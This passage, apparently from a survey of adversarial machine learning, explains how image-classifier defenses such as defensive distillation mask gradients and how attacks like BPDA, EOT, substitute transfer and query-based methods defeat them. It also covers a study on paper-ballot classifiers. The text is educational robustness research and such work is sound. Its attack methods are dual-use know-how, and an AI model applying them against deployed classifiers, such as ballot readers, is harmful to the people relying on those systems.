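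Two other methods from 2026 mainly reduce the resources that adversarial training needs. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start from a pretrained network and update only the roughly 5% of its parameters that receive the largest gradients under attack. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this gave 3.0 points more clean accuracy and 2.8 points more accuracy under 20-step PGD than LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a network through a small set of added weights. The method was more robust than adversarial training of all the parameters on one of three transformers, including under AutoAttack, and nearly as robust on the other two.

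In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) vary the size of the attack step in one-step adversarial training. They report higher clean accuracy than earlier one-step methods, with equal or better robustness. Many of those methods avoid a sudden collapse of robustness by restricting the network's flexibility, which lowers clean accuracy. *SORA* can remove this additional loss without reducing the loss that remains in training with many attack steps.

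## How gradient masking hides the attack direction

Gradient masking made *MeanSparse* look more robust under AutoAttack than it was. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which uses it for defenses that build a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the same training image closest, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero.

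A gradient can also exist but be useless to an attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) therefore counts gradients as masked whenever they don't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) uses a thought experiment to show why gradient masking protects so little. A classifier assigns an image a 99.9% probability of being an airplane and a 0.1% probability of being a cat. Tiny changes to the pixels shift these probabilities slightly, so an attacker can work out which changes make "cat" more likely. If the defender makes the classifier output only the label "airplane", tiny changes no longer alter the output, and the gradient is zero. But the classifier still labels every image as it did before, so the same adversarial images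 still fool it.

If a single pixel's value is 0.50, the classifier's decision boundary is at 0.52 and the budget is 0.03, the attacker can move the pixel to 0.53 and change the label, whether or not there is a gradient at 0.50. To make this image robust, a defense would have to push the boundary past 0.53. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the same distinction between masking and real robustness, which requires a boundary further from the image.

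A gradient describes the effect of infinitely small changes, but an attacker can make changes up to a finite size. A network's output can be completely flat around an image even when a decision boundary lies just outside the flat region. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* therefore treats robustness to infinitesimal changes as a form of gradient masking, and recommends that defenders work on robustness to larger, finite changes.

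Some defenses mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known masking defense. The defense was meant to make networks smoother, so that small changes to an image would have less effect, rather than to hide gradients. It adapts distillation, which compresses a large network by training a smaller one on its outputs, but uses two networks of the same size.

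The method changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores $z_i$ (called logits) into probabilities. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation then works as follows.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
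2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

In early tests, Papernot and colleagues used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount to reach a chosen wrong label. With a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

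They argued that a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. They derived a formula in which the gradient of each probability shrinks as $T$ grows if the logits stay fixed. They suggested that the weights would keep this lower sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1.

Training at temperature 100 divides the logits by 100, and the network compensates by making them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of an ordinary network's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average, compared with 482 for a network distilled at temperature 100. When the temperature goes back to 1, these larger logits are no longer divided.

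With two classes, one can follow the effect on the gradient exactly. Let $g$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the wrong class. At temperature 1, the usual loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-g})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}\,\nabla_x g.$$

The vector $\nabla_x g$ contains the direction an attacker needs. The fraction in front of it is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class, and it scales the vector.

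| Network | Logit gap $g$ | Temperature | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 0.0067 |
| Distilled at $T = 20$, during training | 100 | 20 | 0.0067 |
| Distilled at $T = 20$, in use | 100 | 1 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ |

The predicted class is the same in all three rows, because it depends only on which logit is larger. But the factor multiplying the gradient shrinks from 0.0067 to almost zero.

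Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which have full precision only down to about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Below that they lose digits, and the smallest positive value is $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. This format can still represent a factor of $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$, though many programs round such small numbers to zero. Even in programs that don't, multiplying the factor by a weight of 0.01 during backpropagation gives zero. At a distillation temperature of 100, a gap of 5 becomes a gap of 500, and the factor itself rounds to zero.

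When the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and PGD stays at its random starting point, which only adds random noise to the image. Both attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic an extremely small gradient would work as well as a large one. However, rounding may not fully explain the failure. Carlini and Wagner's longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports that FGSM still failed after they scaled the logits back down, and they could not explain why.

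Papernot and colleagues had recorded the vanishing gradients themselves. Distillation at temperature 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with a mean gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. They took this as evidence of robustness, although they warned in the same paper that limiting a network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes doesn't solve the problem of adversarial perturbations.

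### How far distillation moves the boundary

If distillation made networks more robust, adversarial examples would lie further from the original images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* measured these distances with attacks that don't depend on the vanishing factor. The attacks found an adversarial example for every randomly chosen wrong label they targeted. The table gives the average perturbation size, with pixel values spanning a range of width 1.

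| Data set and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled at $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is a fair summary for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation did move the decision boundary. The average ℓ∞ perturbation grew by about 80%, from 3.3 to 5.9 brightness levels, but this was too small a change to matter because 5.9 is still within the usual budget of 8.

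An independent test gives a similar picture. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label and therefore needs no gradient at all. Its perturbations of the distilled network were larger by about a sixth on MNIST and more than twice as large on CIFAR-10. (The measure is a squared distance, so on CIFAR-10 the distance itself grew by about half.)

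The temperature experiments are more damaging to the original claim, because raising the temperature made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples any further away. On MNIST, the older attack's success rate fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. Over the same range, Carlini and Wagner found no relationship between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example (correlation −0.05).

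### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defense's design can spoil the gradient.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that shows which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, a value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. Raising it to 0.69 gives the same row, so the derivative is zero. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 can raise it to 0.711, which exceeds the 0.7 threshold and turns another zero into a one. JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to fewer brightness levels cause the same problem.

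The designers of thermometer encoding wanted to make networks less linear because they accepted Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that linearity causes adversarial examples. They reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 without adversarial training, but accuracy fell under attacks designed to get around the encoding's missing derivative.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defense takes an ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels, enlarges it to a random size of up to 330 by 330, and places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Each gradient the attacker computes is correct for one combination, but the defense will probably use another when it classifies the altered image.

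Suppose raising a certain pixel value helps the attacker under 55% of the combinations and hurts by the same amount under the other 45%. On balance the attacker should raise it, but a gradient from a single random combination has the wrong sign 45% of the time. If all pixels behave like this, an attack based on one such gradient changes, on average, 45% of the pixels in the wrong direction. These changes cancel most of the correct ones, so the attack has only a tenth of the effect it would have with every sign right. Averaging gradients over many random draws reveals the best direction.

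Stochastic activation pruning puts the randomness inside the network instead. It sets some of the values in each layer to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense passes the image through a very long computation. PixelDefend "purifies" each image before classification using a generative model, a network trained to judge how probable an image is. It rebuilds the image value by value, looking for the most probable version within the budget, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all these steps to compute the gradient. If every step halves the result, a derivative of 1 becomes too small for a 32-bit number after 150 steps. If every step multiplies it by 1.5, it exceeds $10^{17}$ after 100 steps.

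PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 with a normally trained classifier. It dismissed attacking the whole system at once, partly because the gradients would vanish and partly because of the computation required. Both reasons concern the difficulty of computing a gradient and do not imply that adversarial examples are rare.

These categories overlap. Defensive distillation has shattered gradients by Athalye and colleagues' definitions, because a numerical problem makes the gradients wrong, but many papers describe them as vanishing. The 2024 defense "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" combines several effects. When its evaluators switched off the random processing, the loss became much smoother, but an attack could still get stuck in a deep local minimum.

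*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing can also mask gradients, though it fits none of the three categories. Label smoothing is a common training technique that replaces a label of 100% "ship" with, say, 90% "ship" and splits the rest among the other classes. Several defenses against adversarial examples use it or something similar, and their designers may not have intended to mask gradients.

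### What masking costs in clean accuracy

Defensive distillation barely lowers clean accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $T = 20$ (Papernot and colleagues) | 99.51% | 99.05% |
| MNIST, $T = 100$ (Carlini and Wagner) | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, $T = 20$ (Papernot and colleagues) | 80.95% | 81.39% |

On CIFAR-10 the distilled network classified 44 more of the 10,000 images correctly, which could easily be chance. On MNIST it classified 46 fewer correctly, a similarly small change, although it nearly doubled the number of errors. Across all the temperatures that Papernot and colleagues tried, the largest drop in accuracy on either data set was 1.37 points. Adversarial training at the usual perturbation budget lowers a wide network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points, and a smaller network's by 12 or 13.

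They listed preserving accuracy among the requirements for a defense, and rejected weight decay (a penalty on large weights) because it prevents a network from fitting the data well. But their CIFAR-10 network was weak by the standards of a few years later, when ordinary networks reached 95% accuracy. These experiments don't show whether the defense would reduce the accuracy of a stronger network, which would have more to lose.

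Masking lowers clean accuracy only slightly because clean accuracy depends only on which class the network predicts. A defense that changes the gradient without changing the predictions can't affect it. In Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment, hiding the probabilities leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Returning to temperature 1, the final step of distillation, can't change a prediction either, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the second network was trained.

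Defenses that alter the image or the network's internal values can reduce clean accuracy more. Stochastic activation pruning lowers it slightly, according to Athalye and colleagues, and the loss grows as the defense drops more values. The deep contractive network, an early design that penalises large gradients in every layer during training, is a clearer exception. The penalty greatly reduces what the network can learn, which lowers its performance.

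The claim that complete defenses lower clean accuracy does not describe most of these defenses well, and the two standard examples differ sharply. A masked network can keep using the non-robust features that adversarial training suppresses, which preserves its clean accuracy but leaves it vulnerable to attack. When a defense reportedly makes a network much more robust without lowering its accuracy, masking is one of the likelier explanations.

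### Ballot classifiers with no defense at all

Gradients can also vanish in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They trained six common types of model in the ordinary way on 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images. One training set contained only clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, and the other added more than 400,000 artificial marks close to the borderline between blank and filled.

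They then ran PGD on a small residual network, ResNet-20, trained on the clear bubbles. The first gradient was zero for all 500 filled and all 500 blank bubbles. A linear classifier trained on the same images had no zero gradients.

The cause is the same as in defensive distillation, except that no one had raised the temperature. Mahmood and colleagues traced it by hand for two similar-looking borderline marks. For one, the network's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8. The probability of the wrong class should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the computation returned zero, so the gradient was also zero. For the other mark, the gap was 36.6, which gave a probability of about $10^{-16}$ and a tiny but usable gradient. The usual training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even after the network classifies every training image correctly, so training on an easy two-class task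 can keep pushing the logits further apart.

Standard attacks made the networks look far more robust than they were. The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy on filled and blank bubbles under APGD with two losses. The first is the usual loss, and the second is based directly on the difference between the logits, which avoids the vanishing factor.

| ℓ∞ budget | Trained with borderline marks, usual loss | Same network, logit loss | Trained on clear bubbles, usual loss | Same network, logit loss |
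|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 32/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The figures for the usual loss can't be right. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so no classifier can score 64% or 100%. True robust accuracy also can't rise with the budget, as it appears to in the second column, because a larger budget permits every smaller perturbation too.

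A network with masked gradients can still be robust. The better attack also failed against the network trained on clear bubbles on every image at 8/255, so the 100% may be close to the truth. The zero gradients made it impossible to tell this network from the one with no robustness at all.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defense. That may be too strong, since *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) had already examined masking in networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data, and such training isn't a defense against adversarial examples either. Mahmood and colleagues attacked common architectures, not the software of any actual voting machine. But the zero gradients came from the standard number formats in PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools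 for building neural networks, and they expect that ballot classifiers built by companies would have the same problem.

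## How attackers get past masked gradients

A network with masked gradients still misclassifies images very close to the originals, so an attacker only needs another way to find those images. The best way depends on what masks the gradient.

### Attacking the logits

Defensive distillation masks the gradient by saturating the softmax, but a white-box attacker can leave the softmax out and work with the logits. With two classes, let $g$ be the correct class's logit minus the other logit. The network is wrong when $g$ is negative, so the attacker can search for a misclassified input by minimising $g$. The gradient of this objective is $\nabla_x g$, without the tiny softmax factor that rounds to zero.

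*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* extends the idea to many classes. To make a network give the wrong label $t$, the attack uses the loss

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. When $\kappa$ is zero, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as no other class has a larger logit than $t$. The attack then minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$, which balances a small perturbation against a wrong label, and a binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ that still succeeds. This is the attack that never failed on distilled networks.

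The choice of loss matters even against an undefended network. On an ordinary MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner tried almost the same formula with probabilities in place of logits. It reached a randomly chosen wrong label for 44% to 74% of images, depending on how they kept the pixel values in range, while the logit version always succeeded. They also found that the gradient of a probability-based loss averaged about a millionth near a clean image and about a half at the closest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the gradient grows.

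Carlini and Wagner had already found a simpler repair, which keeps the softmax but divides the logits by the distillation temperature again. At temperature 20, a logit gap of 100 becomes a gap of 5, and the factor in front of the gradient returns to 0.0067. They made this change, and two smaller ones, to the few-pixel attack that had failed against distillation. On MNIST networks distilled at temperature 100, its success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with about 36 changed pixels per digit. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% of digits and needed 45 pixels. These results give little sign that distillation protects a network, though they don't show that it is harmful, since Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

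### Gradients from another network

An attacker who can't get useful gradients from the target can use a different network's gradients to make adversarial images, then transfer them to the target. Kurakin and colleagues point out that masking barely moves the decision boundaries. Images that fool an unmasked network with similar boundaries will therefore often fool the masked one too. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states more generally that transfer can evade any defense that interferes with the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's wrong predictions on them.

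*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* shows how to build a second network, called a substitute, when the attacker can only get labels from the target.

1. Collect a few images, for instance ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels it returns.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel value a small step, up or down according to the sign of the substitute's gradient for the recorded label. These are the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, so the target's labels there are especially informative.
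5. Repeat from step 2 with the larger set, then run an ordinary attack such as FGSM on the finished substitute.

Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 initial digits become 800 after three rounds. With 800 queries and a simple logistic regression as the substitute, the attack made a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of adversarial digits, and one hosted by Google 88.94%. (The budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither classifier had a defense.)

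The substitute's gradients must have similar signs to the target's, but the substitute doesn't have to be especially accurate. If every sign agreed, FGSM would produce the same perturbation for both networks. On MNIST, the signs agreed far more often than they would by chance, particularly for pixels near the centre, where the digits are.

To test the substitute attack on masked gradients, Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks, but the images it produced on substitutes fooled the distilled networks at every temperature. The substitute learns the target's labels but isn't distilled, so its gradients are intact.

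Carlini and Wagner broke distillation by transfer as well, this time with an ordinary network trained on real digits. They raised $\kappa$ in the formula above, which makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a margin of $\kappa$. Nearly all adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary networks once the margin reached about 20, but transfer to a distilled network needed a margin of 40 to succeed every time. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation, so distillation did make the attack somewhat harder, which fits the small shift in the decision boundary. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method, partly through transfer, and proposes a revised version.

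Transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on a substitute model, are not always reliable. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the share of examples that also fool the target ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Attackers can improve their chances by making examples that fool several substitutes at once. A defender learns little from a failed transfer attack, because the target may be robust or the substitute may just be a poor match.

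### Backward pass differentiable approximation

A white-box attacker can usually do better than transfer. If a defense rounds pixel values or compresses the image before classifying it, only that step lacks a useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues therefore run the real defense on the forward pass, but replace that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

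Often the approximation can be trivial. A preprocessing step $g$ that is meant to leave the picture recognisable returns something close to its input, so the attacker can pretend that its derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

In words, the attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image, and applies it to the original.

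For example, suppose a defense rounds one pixel's value $x$ to the nearest tenth. The classifier then computes the score $s(u) = 0.45 - u^2$ from the rounded value $u$, and a positive score means "ship". The pixel starts at 0.62, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.05, in steps of 0.02.

| | Pixel value | After rounding | Score | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 | −1.2 |
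| After one step | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 | −1.2 |
| After two steps | 0.66 | 0.7 | −0.04 | 0 | −1.4 |

The true gradient is zero throughout, so PGD would never move the pixel. The BPDA gradient is the derivative of the score, $-2u$, at the rounded value. It is negative, so raising the pixel should lower the score. The first step has no visible effect, but the second moves the pixel past 0.65 and changes the label.

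The forward pass has to use the real defense. An attacker who ignored the rounding would compute a score of 0.001 at 0.67, the limit of the budget, and might conclude that the image was safe. Athalye and colleagues report that using the approximation on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. BPDA often needs extra steps because each one follows a slightly wrong gradient.

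Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. To attack it, BPDA replaced every sharp jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope. The encoding's designers had reported 50% robust accuracy, measured with their own attack. BPDA reduced that to 1% at half their perturbation budget and 0% at the full budget. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the network had trained only against the designers' weak attack.

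### Expectation over transformation

Against a defense that makes random choices, expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. If $t$ is a random transformation of the image, such as a resizing, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from $k$ random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

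When a pixel's gradient has the right sign in only 55% of random draws, as in the earlier case, the attacker can get the right sign more often by averaging more gradients.

| Gradients averaged | Pixels moved in the right direction | Effect, compared with every sign right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 10% |
| 11 | 63% | 27% |
| 101 | 84% | 69% |
| 1,001 | over 99% | over 99% |

An attack with many steps can use fewer draws per step, because it draws again at each step and many of the errors cancel. Against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly zeroes values inside the network, Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough. The defense's designers had tested it only with one step along one random gradient, the attack in the first row of the table. With EOT, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

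An attack on a randomized defense could succeed by luck, so Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it ten times out of ten. Accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10%.

The random resizing and padding defense had received a more serious test. Its designers optimised a perturbation against a small, fixed set of size and position patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible, but an attacker can sample from the 12,528 combinations instead of going through all of them. Their perturbation also became tailored to the few patterns in the fixed set and didn't work on others. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step. It reduced accuracy to zero and forced the network to give a randomly chosen wrong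 label on every image, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

Attackers need both techniques to break some defenses. One ICLR paper proposed five ways of transforming an ImageNet photograph before classification. EOT alone defeated random cropping and rescaling, and BPDA alone defeated JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. The two strongest transformations are random and have no usable derivative. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other rebuilds the photograph from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues averaged BPDA gradients over random draws, which reduced the strongest defense's accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

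### Reparameterization

Defense-GAN protects digit classifiers with a generator, a network $G$ that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image resembling a handwritten digit. To classify an image $x$, the defense searches for the $z$ whose digit $G(z)$ lies closest to $x$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead. The search takes many steps of gradient descent from several starting points. An attacker who differentiates through all of these steps gets vanishing or exploding gradients. When the designers tried this attack, it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the perturbation.

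Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the search. The attacker considers only images that the search would leave alone, which here means images that the generator can produce itself. Instead of changing pixels, the attack changes $z$:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the classifier gets $G(z)$ wrong. Computing the gradient now takes one pass through the generator. Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial digit for every image this way, in less than a minute each, with perturbations only about 1.4 times as large as an undefended classifier required.

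This would defeat a Defense-GAN that always found the closest digit, but the real one searches imperfectly. It changes even images that the generator produced, which often destroys the adversarial effect. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, cutting its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%, although they tested a version built on a newer generative model than the original used. Reparameterization alone therefore did not break any complete defense in their study.

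### Attacks without a gradient

An attacker can also do without backpropagation entirely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate each slope by querying the target on both sides of the image:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ picks out pixel value $i$ and $h$ is a small distance. In the rounding example, queries at 0.61 and 0.63 both return 0.09, so the estimate is as useless as the true gradient. Queries at 0.57 and 0.67 return 0.09 and −0.04, which gives a slope of −1.3, close to what BPDA found. The method is expensive, however. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore update a few values at a time and start with the most important ones.

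Square Attack works without estimating a slope. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a random search that changes a square patch of the image and keeps the change only if it lowers the attacker's loss. Applied to the single pixel above, such a search would reject a move to 0.64, which leaves the loss unchanged, and accept a move to 0.66, which lowers it.

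The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, usually random noise, and moves towards the original photograph in small random steps, rejecting any step that would make the label correct. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* compares it with three gradient-based attacks on undefended networks, and its results were surprisingly close to theirs. On CIFAR-10 its typical perturbation was slightly smaller than any of theirs. On MNIST it was about 28% longer than the best of them, and on one large ImageNet network about 15% longer.

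Defenders have also tried to mask these signals. Javeri and colleagues alter the probabilities a classifier returns to mislead attackers who estimate gradients from them. They report that attacks then need more queries, with no loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy stays the same because the top label never changes, but this also means that every image that fooled the classifier before still does. The defense may well hinder an attacker who relies on the probabilities and can make few queries, which is the only case it was built for. The Boundary Attack ignores the probabilities, so it should work as well as before.

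### Nine defenses at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA and reparameterization to test recent defenses. They examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of those completely and one partially. The attacks kept to each paper's own threat model, so they were stronger only because they searched better within the same limits.

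| Defense | Data set | Budget | Type of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 0%† |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Shattered | 0%† |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
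| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Vanishing | 9%† |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Vanishing | 55%‡ |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | None found | 15% |

† The paper also proposes combining the defense with adversarial training; the figure is for the defense alone.

‡ The principle behind the defense has 0% accuracy, but the imperfect search makes the theoretically best attack fail.

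The ℓ2 budgets look small because they are averages per pixel. Some of the numbers differ slightly from those in the text of the same paper. For example, the text gives a budget of 0.01 for input transformations and a figure of 16% for cascade adversarial training. These differences don't affect the overall result.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input's neighbours are spread around it inside the network. Its designers proposed it as a way of studying and recognising adversarial examples, not as a defense, which makes it unusual on this list. A much simpler attack defeated it than the others. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples with a large margin and ignored the detector, which passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Of the eight others on the list, six relied on obfuscated gradients, and five of those six failed completely.

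The combinations marked † keep some robustness, but it appears to come from the adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding to an adversarially trained network made it less robust, and adding PixelDefend did not improve robustness.

### Why adversarial training kept 47%

Both defenses without obfuscated gradients are forms of adversarial training. The cascade version keeps only 15% accuracy under attack, but its designers had run a strong attack themselves and claimed no more than that. Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% at the same perturbation budget.

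At the larger budget of 0.031, attacks still succeeded against Mądry and colleagues' network on more than half of the test images, including those it misclassified without an attack. This is a large drop in accuracy, but it is also evidence that the gradients were useful, because PGD could follow them to adversarial examples where these existed. On the remaining images, the search ran normally and raised the loss, but the network still correctly classified the highest-loss point PGD could reach within the budget.

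The linear "ship" classifier described earlier illustrates the difference. The worst perturbation lowered its score by 0.96, enough to change the label of an image with a score of 0.5. An image with a score of 1.5 drops to 0.54 and keeps its label, even though no better attack exists. If a defense merely hid the gradient, the first image would also appear safe until someone recovered the gradient's direction by one of the methods above.

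On a deep network, PGD may still miss a more damaging perturbation, and Athalye and colleagues say only that they believe this form of adversarial training doesn't obfuscate gradients. Later attacks have supported that belief. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04% two years afterwards, only three points below their figure. By contrast, thermometer encoding's accuracy fell from 50% to zero after a single change in how the attacker computed the gradient.

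## When adversarial training learns to mask gradients

Mądry and colleagues' network kept most of its measured robustness because they trained it against PGD. The same training loop with a weaker attack can unintentionally produce a network with masked gradients.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training should minimise the highest loss within the budget, but in practice it minimises the loss at whatever perturbation its attack returns. With FGSM, the objective becomes

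$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta(\theta),\, y)\big], \qquad \delta(\theta) = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The FGSM perturbation depends on the network's weights, so training can lower the adversarial loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its gradient can change so that FGSM returns a weak perturbation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) calls the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

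Suppose an image has a single pixel, whose value the attacker can change by up to 8 levels. In both networks below, the loss rises slightly just above the clean value, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 8 levels.

| Network | Loss at −8 | Loss at 0 | Loss at +8 | Training loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Masked | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

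The masked network has the lower training loss, although an attacker who tries −8 defeats it easily. An exact inner maximisation would have found −8 and given this network a training loss of 3.00.

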